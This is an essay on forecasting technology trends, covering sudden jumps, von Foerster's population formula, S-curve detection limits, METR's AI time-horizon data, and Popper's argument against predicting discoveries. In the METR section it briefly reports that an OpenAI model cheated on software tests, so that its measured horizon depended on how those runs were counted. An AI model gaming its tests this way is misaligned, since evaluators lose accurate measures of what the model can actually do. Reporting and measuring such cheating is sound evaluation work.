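Some forecasters expect growth to accelerate, the opposite of damping. The inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year annually within ten years. The programmer Dan Luu, who graded old predictions by well-known futurists, points out that US life expectancy was actually rising by about 0.2 years annually. Luu judged that 7% of the predictions on a widely cited list of Kurzweil's had come true, compared with a claimed 86%. These are one person's grades, and many of the predictions were about what new technology would do for people rather than the next value in a series. They show how badly trend-based forecasting can go when the forecaster assumes acceleration and reads the data optimistically. The hindcasts did neither, so these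 grades don't contradict them.

### A survey of sudden jumps

Farmer and Lafond measured how far costs deviated from their trends, whether suddenly or gradually. AI Impacts looked specifically for abrupt jumps. Its researchers gathered suspected cases from their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public. For each case, they chose a quantity with historical data, such as the speed of crossing the Atlantic or the length of the longest bridge span.

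They then compared each new data point with what the earlier trend would have predicted. In their example, a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. At the old rate, the extra 200 units would have taken 100 years. They took five, so the jump put the quantity 95 years ahead of the old trend. The researchers also judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point fell well outside any plausible continuation of it.

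AI Impacts found ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, including the first nuclear weapons and the first intercontinental missile. Five more clearly brought between ten and a hundred years of progress. Another 48 departed from the best-guess trend by at least ten years, but the earlier data were too short, noisy or irregular for the jump to be convincing. AI Impacts describes much of its data as somewhat unreliable, though it would be surprised if better data changed the list of ten by more than three events.

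The estimated frequency of jumps depends on the denominator. AI Impacts reports 37 trends in one place and 38 in others, and it uses 38 to calculate its percentages.

| Measure of frequency | Large, clear jumps |
|---|---|
| Trends with at least one | 32% |
| New data points that were one | 1.4% |
| Average number per trend per year | 0.001 |
| Share of all progress that came from them | 14% |

A forecaster could quote the first row to argue that jumps are common, or the third to argue that they happen once in a thousand years. The yearly figure is especially hard to interpret because some records go back thousands of years and have very few early data points. Most of the jumps happened after 1800, but it is unclear whether this is because technology began to progress faster or because the records improved.

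Because AI Impacts went looking for abrupt progress, none of these numbers is a base rate for technology in general, and it treats them as at most a loose upper bound. Features of products, such as the size of ships or the firing rate of guns, averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, including unclear ones, compared with 0.7 for all other quantities. A customer with enough money can make ship size jump by ordering an enormous ship, which isn't possible with a quantity like superconducting temperature.

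The survey also counts only jumps above the trend, so it misses trends that slow or stall. After the Egyptians built their tallest pyramid, nearly four thousand years passed before anyone built a taller structure. Extrapolating the growth of the pyramids would have produced a badly wrong forecast, but the survey does not count such failures.

AI Impacts looked briefly at trend breaks and found a fairly sharp one in 15 of the 38 trends. In 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a jump. Shortly after the invention of the printing press, the doubling time for the number of books produced in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43, a break that was clearer than any jump. AI Impacts warns that the link between jumps and faster growth was a quick observation that needs checking. If the link is real, a forecaster who has just seen a jump should not expect the old rate to resume.

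All ten of the trends that looked linear at some times and exponential at others had at least one jump, whereas the 20 with a consistent shape were about half as likely to have one. Part of this difference may come from how the researchers classified the trends, since a jump makes a trend look irregular. The result may therefore give less reason to trust steady trends than the figures suggest.

The count also depends on the curve that the researchers expect progress to follow. AI Impacts finds several jumps of more than ten years' progress in the size of British warships if it assumes linear or exponential growth. The jumps disappear if it instead fits a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever more steeply and becomes infinite at a definite date. For warships, that date was in the late 1860s, so growth could not have stayed on the curve. On many measures, it took about forty years for any ship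 to exceed the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of the 1850s.

### The population forecast for 13 November 2026

The best-known hyperbolic forecast was of world population. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a formula in *Science* under which the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

They began with a general equation in which a population of *N* people grows at a rate of *a* per person per year. If *a* is constant, growth is exponential. If *a* falls as the population becomes denser, because its members compete for food and space, the result is an S-curve, which fits fruit flies in a bottle quite well. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people are different because they communicate and cooperate. A larger population might therefore be better at overcoming hazards and improving its living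 conditions, so *a* might rise with *N*. They assumed that *a* is proportional to *N*^(1/*k*), which leads to

*N* = *K* / (*t*₀ − *t*)^*k*.

In this formula, *K* is a constant, unrelated to the volatility above, and *t*₀ is the date on which *N* becomes infinite. They fitted the formula to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958 and obtained a *t*₀ of 2026.87, a *K* of 1.79 × 10¹¹ and a *k* of 0.99.

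Since *k* is almost 1, the growth rate is nearly proportional to the number of people, and each doubling takes about half the time left before *t*₀. In 1960, with 67 years left, the population would take about 34 years to double, then about 17, then about 8. Infinitely many doublings fit into the 67 years, which is impossible with exponential growth, however fast.

The curve fit the data well, with a typical deviation of about 7% over nearly two thousand years, and the researchers put the uncertainty in the date at 5.5 years either way. In a kind of hindcast, they reported that with the population figures available in their times, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But this only checks whether older data lead to a similar *t*₀. It assumes that the curve continues to *t*₀, which was what was in doubt.

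The data fixed the date less firmly than the stated uncertainty suggests. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the model, notes that a date around 2100 with a *k* of 1.17 also gives a reasonably good fit. Von Foerster and his colleagues also calculated that the formula put the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

The forecast nevertheless did well for decades. The table shows the formula's mid-year value for each year in which the population reached another billion. Each growth rate is the average since the previous row.

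| Year | Actual population (billions) | Formula (billions) | Actual yearly growth | Yearly growth in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3 | 2.8 | – | – |
| 1974 | 4 | 3.6 | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| 1987 | 5 | 4.7 | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| 1999 | 6 | 6.8 | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| 2011 | 7 | 12.0 | 1.3% | 4.8% |
| 2022 | 8 | 41.6 | 1.2% | 11.3% |

In 1987, Stuart Umpleby titled a follow-up article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), the formula was more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections, and the population began to fall behind it around 1993. Willms writes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead in 1994. The disagreement is small, since the formula gives 5.6 billion for that year, close to the actual number.

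The growth rate had departed from the forecast much earlier. In UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity’s collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says population growth peaked in the early 1960s, just after the forecast appeared. Growth then slowed, while the formula required it to accelerate. But the population had started above the curve and grew faster than the curve for some years, so the total took about three decades to fall below the forecast. Anyone who checked only the total would have thought the forecast was holding long after its main assumption had failed.

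That assumption was that more people would mean faster growth. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) attributes the earlier acceleration to medicine, hygiene and better food supplies, which allowed more children to survive without parents choosing to have more of them. As mortality fell, families began to have fewer children, particularly as contraception spread and people moved to cities, and population growth slowed. Two thousand years of population totals contained almost no information about this fall in births, because it had barely begun in most of the world.

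Von Foerster and his colleagues did not think the outcome was inevitable. They offered their formula partly as an argument for population control, and calculated that people would have to cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level to stop growth. According to IBTimes UK, the global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. The population is still growing because people live longer and the large generations born earlier have had children, but Origo reports that the United Nations expects it to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

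## Can a forecaster tell from the data when a trend will bend?

World population stayed close to von Foerster's curve for about three decades after its growth rate peaked. When a trend follows an S-curve toward a ceiling, the mathematics of the curve limits how early a forecaster can detect the ceiling from the data.

### The gap between an S-curve and an exponential

The standard S-curve is the logistic. With a ceiling *C*, an early growth rate *r* and an inflection point at time *t*₀, its value is

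*L* = *C* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀))).

Long before *t*₀, the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 hardly matters. The logistic then almost coincides with the exponential

*E* = *C* e^(*r*(*t* − *t*₀)),

which is the path the quantity would take if there were no ceiling. To compare the two, let *x* stand for e^(*r*(*t* − *t*₀)). Then *E* = *Cx* and *L* = *Cx*/(1 + *x*), so

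*L*/*E* = 1/(1 + *x*) = 1 − *L*/*C*.

The logistic falls below its matching exponential by exactly the fraction *L*/*C*, the share of the ceiling already reached, so at 10% of the ceiling the gap is 10%. The growth rate drops by the same proportion. A quantity that used to double every four months would then take only about 4.4 months to double.

The rest of the bend, from 10% to 50% of the ceiling, takes only about 13 months. Over that range, *x* rises ninefold, from 1/9 to 1, which is 3.17 doublings at four months each.

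Suppose three quantities all stand at 100 today and started out doubling every four months. One has no ceiling, and the other two have ceilings of 10,000 and 1,000.

| | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months ago | 1.56 | 1.58 | 1.73 |
| 12 months ago | 12.5 | 12.6 | 13.7 |
| Today | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| In 12 months | 800 | 748 | 471 |
| In 24 months | 6,400 | 3,926 | 877 |
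| In 36 months | 51,200 | 8,380 | 983 |

The three histories never differ by more than about 11%, but in three years the first quantity will be 52 times the third. Real forecasters have a harder task than the table suggests, because they have to estimate the matching exponential from the same readings. If those readings have already started to bend, the fitted line will shift part of the way toward them.

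### Gaps and measurement error

METR publishes error estimates for its time horizons, which show how large a gap must be before anyone could detect it. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the choice of tasks alone often leaves a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

Suppose that factor of two is a 95% interval, that the errors in different readings are independent, and that the forecaster somehow knows the matching exponential. The number of readings needed to distinguish a gap *g* from zero is then

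(ln 2 / ln(1/(1 − *g*)))².

| Share of the ceiling reached, and gap | Months until the inflection, at a four-month doubling time | Readings needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27 | about 4,800 |
| 10% | 13 | 44 |
| 20% | 8 | 10 |
| 33% | 4 | 3 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 |

To detect a bend, a forecaster would need several consecutive readings from the bend onward. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which re-estimated models' time horizons on a larger set of tasks, covered only 14 models. It gives a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161 days, so a 10% slowdown could easily fall within that interval.

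The errors aren't independent either, because every model attempts the same tasks. A shared error that changed every horizon by the same factor would not affect the shape of the curve, but many of METR's errors mainly affect the newest and strongest models, where a bend would appear. In March 2026, METR fixed a statistical mistake that had raised recent horizons more than older ones, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. Other reasonable ways of fitting the success curve would lower them by up to 35%. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, leaving out the publicly available tasks cuts the horizon by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. A logistic curve that has reached 40% of its ceiling is below its early exponential trend by the same percentage.

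Part of the problem is a shortage of long tasks. The LessWrong essay *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks covered the one-to-four-hour range, where METR measured most of 2025's progress. The newer set has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people successfully completing only five of them. It estimated the times for the rest, and its analysis suggests that about one estimate in five is wrong by more than a factor of four.

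METR nevertheless fits an exponential and rejects the logistic. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts new measurements, gives two reasons. METR has seen no sign of growth slowing, and a logistic fitted only to its early part can produce "wildly different asymptotes" from small differences in the data. The second is a good reason not to trust a fitted ceiling, but it also weakens the first, since a ceiling could be fairly close without any visible slowing. If a forecaster can detect only gaps of 50% or more, an apparently straight trend shows that the quantity is less than halfway to its ceiling, which guarantees only that there is room for one more doubling.

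The LessWrong post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* tested this with a different statistical model, borrowed from educational testing, that estimates each AI system's ability and each task's difficulty together. It compared four paths for ability over time. One corresponded to exponential growth in the horizon, two to faster growth, and one levelled off. All four had a Brier score of 0.067. This score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of success and the outcome, so lower is better. The four paths also predicted held-out data about equally well, but the one that levelled off almost never reached month-long tasks.

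A METR researcher objected that the analysis had left out models from before 2023, and guessed that the exponential or a slightly faster curve would fit better if they were included. When the post's author added the older data, the four paths still fitted about equally well.

### A bend dated to June 2025

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data fitted a plateau at least as well as an exponential. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper. METR had fitted a logistic curve to its earlier data and found an inflection point far in the future.

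One reason for the early date is that Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the raw horizons, which gives the longest ones far more weight. METR instead fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons, so being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for every model. On METR's original task set, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 173 minutes and the first GPT-4 had one of 5.4 minutes. In Ge and colleagues' fit, a 10% error for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max adds about ten times as much to the total squared error as predicting double the true value for GPT-4. The shape of their curve therefore depends mostly on the few models released in 2025.

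The horizons of those models rose by roughly equal amounts over the year, which looks like the middle of an S-curve on a linear scale. On a log scale, the growth rate depends on the starting point. The doubling time was about five and a half months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February, 56 minutes) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November), faster than METR's long-run figure of seven months. Measured from o3 (April, 94 minutes) instead, it was about eight months.

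The logistic also has a ceiling as an extra parameter, in addition to the starting level and growth rate that an exponential has. If the ceiling is far enough away, the logistic is practically identical to an exponential, so the best logistic can never fit worse on the same measure of error. A better fit to past data is therefore weak evidence for the ceiling.

Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for their logistic curve and 340 for METR's exponential. If the unit is minutes, as the sizes suggest, the typical errors are about 5 and 18 minutes. But METR fitted its exponential to minimise errors in the logarithms, not in minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that comparing curves fitted so differently is unfair, and that they had too little data to test any of the curves on models they hadn't used for fitting.

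They also proposed a model with two parts, based on how the technology had developed. Developers first improved language models mainly by training larger ones on more data. From September 2024, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview, they also trained models to reason through a problem in steps before answering. Ge and colleagues treated the two sources of ability as multiplying each other:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

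Here γ₁ and γ₂ are constants estimated from the data. "Base" and "reasoning" are each a logistic function of the model's release date, except that "reasoning" is zero for models without that training. The researchers fitted this equation to the models' successes and failures on individual tasks. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for the base curve and 6 June 2026 for the reasoning curve.

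In this account, reasoning added new growth just as base models were slowing down. Ge and colleagues proved that a series of such technologies can sustain rapid growth until the last one flattens, so growth would plateau only if no further breakthrough arrived. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off. The paper's two curves place the main slowdown about a year apart, although both describe the same 15 models.

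Ge and colleagues wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth were fragile. They wrote that they did not aim "to establish a rigorous forecast" and that continued exponential growth was plausible. It would be unfair to treat their paper as a confident prediction that AI was about to stall, but the claim that the inflection had already passed can be checked against later measurements.

### What METR measured next

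A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR's values on either side of the single logistic's inflection point, 6 June 2025, were 94 minutes for o3 and 109 minutes for Grok 4, so the curve's ceiling must have been roughly 200 minutes.

The next table gives METR's estimates in hours, with confidence intervals in brackets. The values for the older models come from METR's January 2026 comparison of its two task sets, which predates the March correction. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the interval for Claude Opus 4.6. The value for Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

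| Model | Added to METR's chart | Original set, 170 tasks | Newer set, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.6 (0.8–2.8) | 2.0 (1.2–3.4) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 (1.1–4.7) | 3.6 (2.0–8.0) |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2.9 (1.4–6.9) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4.8 (1.8–21) | 5.3 (2.8–12) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | 12 (5–66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | – | at least 16 |

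The data in Ge and colleagues' paper stop at GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Before the paper appeared, METR had published a horizon of almost five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, though the estimate's uncertainty interval extended below two hours. Eleven days after the paper's date, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon about four times the ceiling implied by the paper.

The change of tasks accounts for some of this difference. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% on the newer set, more than that of any other model METR re-estimated. If the ceiling also rose by 55%, it would be just over five hours. The best estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is more than twice that, and the figure without public tasks is still higher, but the lower end of its interval is about five hours. This measurement alone doesn't quite rule out the plateau, but together with the one for Claude Mythos Preview, it makes a ceiling of about five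 hours very hard to defend.

The exact size of the increase is much less certain. David Rein of METR, whom Lee quotes, called the measurement of Claude Opus 4.6 "extremely noisy". Lee says the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be a statistical artifact, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks are that long. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted runs in which the model cheated.

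In November 2026, METR released an update with harder tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, some capabilities were still improving exponentially, while AI models did worse on tasks requiring judgement. Ge and colleagues had predicted with their two-part model that the overall time horizon would start levelling off in July.

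The two-part model's forecasts had also been too low before July, as had those from METR's old exponential trend, which the model was meant to challenge as too optimistic. If GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173-minute horizon had doubled every seven months, it would have reached about six and a half hours by early July 2026, or ten hours with a 55% increase to account for the new tasks. Claude Mythos Preview had exceeded both figures by May.

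None of this contradicts Ge and colleagues' more general argument that the data available in 2025 could not rule out a plateau. But the data could not confirm one either, and the estimated date of the inflection depended heavily on the fitting method.

### Solar panels and birth rates

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* lists slowdowns that people announced too soon. Ge and colleagues' paper comes first, followed by the solar projections in the *World Energy Outlook*, the annual report of the International Energy Agency (IEA). The slowdown in the IEA's projections came from its forecasters' assumptions about energy policy and markets, not from the shape of a curve.

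Critics of the International Energy Agency's solar projections usually cite a chart by the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra, which compares each year's projections with the solar capacity that countries later installed. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how each new report raised its starting point to match the latest installations, then projected that annual installations would stay at about that level. Installations grew again the following year. pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reported that the agency's central scenario that year even projected a fall in annual installations, to 90 gigawatts by 2035.

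If annual installations stay constant, each year's panels still add to total solar capacity, but exponential growth in annual sales stops at once. Koomey considers this inconsistent with what people know about solar costs, which had fallen by 20–25% with each doubling of cumulative production. If the world kept installing about 100 gigawatts a year for two decades, panels would become much cheaper, and buyers should then want more of them.

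The IEA could reply that these were scenarios, not forecasts. Its central scenario at the time, the New Policies Scenario, assumed that governments would renew their existing policies as they expired. In the 2017 report's model, renewing policies rather than letting them lapse almost doubled annual installations by 2040. Koomey answers that if policy had caused the earlier growth, continuing the same policies should have allowed growth to continue. He suspects that the model arbitrarily limited how much solar and wind power a grid could absorb.

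A later study, summarised by pv magazine, examined every *World Energy Outlook* from 1993 to 2022. It found that the agency's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but its projections of renewable electricity were far too low, especially for solar, the technology that was growing fastest.

Unforeseen events can also make a reasonable projection too low. Between 2020 and 2022, the IEA raised its forecast of renewable growth by 76%, according to Carbon Brief's *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after 'largest ever' revision*. The agency attributed the 2022 revision to the global energy crisis, which nobody could have predicted from past solar installations, and to the policies governments adopted in response.

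The third example is falling birth rates. Demographers use the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life at current rates. Fertility cannot fall forever, and the United Nations has repeatedly projected that it would soon level off or recover in countries where it then kept falling. Inside Story noted that the UN assumed China's fertility would rise steadily for the rest of the century, although births there had fallen for three years in a row and in 2019 were the lowest since 1961.

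Do the Math's *Whiff After Whiff* (2024) compared earlier UN projections with the UN's later data and found that the projections had badly missed the drop in fertility. But the blog mostly chose countries where fertility had fallen by the largest fraction between 2010 and 2019. Even if the UN's errors had balanced out worldwide, its fertility projections would look too high for countries chosen that way. In tropical Africa, by contrast, fertility fell more slowly than the UN had expected, and it had to revise its population projections upwards.

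Astral Codex Ten's list has the same weakness, since it includes only slowdowns predicted too early. A list of slowdowns that forecasters missed would include von Foerster's population formula. Astral Codex Ten also notes that South Korea's birth rate may recently have levelled off. If so, anyone who had predicted this every year would have been wrong many times before being right, and would have learned nothing from the curve about when it would happen.

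### How forecasts of AI have fared

Forecasters of AI have also been wrong in both directions. The Forecasting Research Institute asks panels of experts and of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, to predict AI's benchmark scores, and the panels' median forecasts were too low. People in laboratory experiments also guess too low when they extend an exponential series, although a panel of experts has more to go on than the numbers.

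*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems soon automate AI research, predicted faster progress than actually occurred. One grading of the scenario put actual progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, and a later one put it at about 75%. At those rates, a year of predicted progress took about 18 months and 16 months respectively. The scenario was still closer to the actual pace than a forecast of stagnation would have been.

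The verdict also depends on what people measure. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares *AI 2027* and extrapolations of METR's trend with data OpenAI released on tasks from its own research. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than either forecast implied. Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks with automatic scoring, while real work is messier. If so, METR's trend could continue on METR's tasks and still poorly predict how useful AI will be to a research team.

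Other evidence from the same months points to faster progress. In November 2026, METR published an investigation of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes its estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz puts the speed-up several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, the scenario that the two gradings had found too fast.

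An abrupt acceleration like this is easier to detect than the approach to a distant ceiling. If an exponential trend suddenly doubles its growth rate, it will reach twice the original forecast after one of the original doubling times. A logistic curve at 1% of its ceiling will be only about 2% below its matching exponential after the same time.

However, outsiders cannot fully check METR's result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it was open to several interpretations. The public record also lacked some of the data points. Mowshowitz explains that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could reasonably have seen a single jump with the Mythos models and no lasting change in the rate of progress. The acceleration became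 clear only when METR included unreleased models.

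## Can paradigm shifts be predicted?

Even with good data, forecasters usually detect a change in a trend only after it has begun. Predicting a paradigm shift looks even harder, because it seems to require knowledge of a method that nobody has invented yet. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that such knowledge is logically impossible, however good the data.

### Popper's argument and the wheel

Popper gave the argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). His target was historicism, his name for theories that claim to predict the course of history from its patterns, laws or trends. One example was Marx's theory that capitalism must give way to socialism. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out five steps:

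1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So historicism fails, because it depends on such a theory.

The argument depends mainly on step 2. Popper found it convincing in itself that "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow", since anyone who fully predicted tomorrow's discovery would already have made it. He admitted that this was not a proof, but said he had given a formal one elsewhere. In it, he argued that no predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, could work out its own future results until it was too late for the answer to count as a prediction, and that the same was true of a whole society of predictors.

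McDonough illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to cause mass starvation because he could not know what people would later learn about growing food. A forecast can also turn out wrong because people learn from it and act differently. Capitalists could read Marx, for example, and change their practices to prevent the revolution he predicted.

Alasdair MacIntyre applied the same reasoning to an invention in *After Virtue* (1981). Suppose someone in the Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. Asked what a wheel is, the forecaster describes a rim, a hub and an axle. The prediction is now false, because the forecaster has just invented the wheel. The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3* explains that MacIntyre considered such "radical conceptual innovation" one of four sources of systematic unpredictability in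 human affairs. Another was that people cannot predict some of their own future actions.

MacIntyre argued in *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972) that the social sciences lack the kind of predictability that scientific explanation requires. In *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?* (1972), Morrison rejected this position, which would make social science impossible. The philosopher Charles Taylor agreed with much of MacIntyre's position, but argued in *A Response to MacIntyre* (1972) that many human events are unpredictable because they partly consist of how people interpret themselves.

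Taylor's point matters more for predicting which quantities people will care about than for predicting a quantity like the cost of a transistor. A forecaster in the valve era, for example, would have had to predict both the transistor and the new interest in miniaturisation.

### What the argument leaves open

MacIntyre's forecaster cannot predict the invention of the wheel without describing the wheel. The forecaster could have predicted that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy stones. That prediction states a problem without describing the solution, so it requires no knowledge from the future. The forecaster could also have guessed how soon somebody would find a solution and how much heavier the loads would become.

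People often predict paradigm shifts. Before the First World War, the *Daily Mail* offered a large cash prize for a flight across the Atlantic. The newspaper had to specify what the winner would achieve, but not how the aircraft would work. In 1964, the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, asked experts to list scientific breakthroughs they considered urgently needed and feasible within 50 years.

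RAND used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. This prevents a dominant person from swaying the group, but the National Research Council reports a concern that pressure towards consensus suppresses valuable information. That could be a serious drawback when only a few specialists have noticed a possible successor to the current technology.

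The history of simultaneous invention suggests that such forecasts are sometimes reasonable. *Progression of the Inevitable* names five inventors of the electric telegraph and three mathematicians who came up with logarithms, and notes that two scientists independently predicted Neptune's existence in 1846. If several people are close to the same solution, its arrival doesn't depend on any one of them. But a list of simultaneous inventions leaves out the problems that nobody solved, so forecasters can't use it to estimate how often promising problems get solved.

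Forecasters can also predict how fast performance will rise without knowing what will raise it. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts predicted technology costs this way, and the size of their errors was fairly predictable. These hindcasts are evidence against Popper's second step if it means that nobody can say anything useful about the results of growing knowledge. The step is plausible if it means only that nobody can state the content of a discovery before making it, but then it doesn't rule out forecasts of cost or performance.

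Popper accepted part of this. As McDonough notes, he said that his argument did not refute every kind of social prediction, and he allowed that economists could predict that certain developments would occur under certain conditions. He was more wary of extrapolation, warning elsewhere in *The Poverty of Historicism* that a trend is not a law, and that a trend that has lasted for hundreds or thousands of years, such as population growth, may change within a decade. Von Foerster and his colleagues published their population formula three years later, and growth rates soon began to fall.

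Describing an invention is also different from having one that works. MacIntyre's forecaster has the concept of a wheel, but no wheel that can carry a load. *The structure of invention* (2007) explains how inventors turn a principle into a device. They need working parts and supporting technologies, each of which raises further problems, and they repeat the process until they can solve every remaining problem physically. This usually takes a long time. During that time, anyone who knows the principle can predict the successor by name without inventing it first.

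### Why the old trend gives little warning

A successor technology can exist for years without affecting the trend that forecasters are watching, partly because it often starts out worse on the established measure. Clayton Christensen's best-known example, in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), was the computer disk drive. Manufacturers of minicomputers, the mid-sized business machines of the time, used drives with 8-inch disks. The table gives Christensen's comparison with the new 5.25-inch drives in 1981.

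| | 8-inch drive | 5.25-inch drive |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 60 megabytes | 10 megabytes |
| Access time | 30 milliseconds | 160 milliseconds |
| Cost per megabyte | $50 | $200 |
| Cost of the drive | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| Volume | 566 cubic inches | 150 cubic inches |
| Weight | 21 pounds | 6 pounds |

The smaller drive held less, was slower and cost four times as much per megabyte, so minicomputer makers had little use for it. Makers of desktop computers bought it because it was small and cost less per drive. Its capacity then grew until it was enough for minicomputers too. A chart of the largest capacity or the lowest cost per megabyte available in 1981 would have left it out.

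The invented device from the first section can show how long a successor may stay hidden. Suppose the old device stands at 320 and doubles every two years. A successor stands at only 20, but doubles every year. It is four doublings behind, so the time it needs to catch up is

4 / (1/1 − 1/2) = 8 years.

Suppose an established device has a performance of 320 that doubles every two years, and a new device has a performance of 20 that doubles every year. The new device catches up after eight years, when both reach 5,120. Until then, a chart of the best performance shows the old trend continuing unchanged. Afterwards, the doubling time on the chart falls from two years to one. In general, the time to catch up is the number of doublings that initially separate the two devices, divided by the difference in their doublings per year.

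Someone who had plotted the successor separately could have predicted the crossing eight years in advance. But it is hard to know beforehand which new technology to plot. New technologies often improve quickly from a low base, and many stall before they catch up. A forecaster who takes every fast-improving rival seriously will predict far more paradigm shifts than occur.

A new technology can overtake the old one on the measure being plotted and still be missing from the chart because it falls below a threshold on another measure. Suppose the new device drains its battery too quickly to be used for the job until year 12, when the old device has reached 20,480 and the new one 81,920. Performance on the chart then quadruples at once, a jump equal to four years of progress at the old rate, although both technologies have improved steadily.

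### Two jumps that a rival's trend could have revealed

Something similar happened with the speed of crossing the Atlantic. AI Impacts includes the first non-stop flight among its ten large, clear jumps. Passenger liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years, with no sign of a coming jump in their speed record. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. Even if it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships.

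Early aeroplanes couldn't cross the Atlantic, because the crossing required a range of about 1,600 miles and they flew only hundreds of feet. Over the next 16 years, engineers improved both range and speed. In 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in a modified bomber in around 16 hours, averaging about four times the speed of the record-holding liner. On a chart of transatlantic speeds, years of progress in aircraft speed therefore appear as a single jump.

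The *Daily Mail* prize suggests that people expected such a flight before anyone managed it. They also needed the trends in aeroplane speed and range to estimate the size of the jump, because the trend in ship speeds would have given them only the speed to beat.

The intercontinental ballistic missile was even more suitable for this kind of forecast, because its range and speed are linked. A ballistic missile coasts without power for most of its flight, so it has to be moving very fast when its engines stop. If one ignores air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a missile launched at 45 degrees that lands at a distance *d* covers the ground at a speed of

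√(*gd*/2),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. For 1,600 miles, or about 2,575 kilometres, this gives 3,550 metres per second, almost 8,000 miles per hour. Any missile of this kind that could cross the Atlantic would therefore be many times faster than the aeroplanes of the 1950s.

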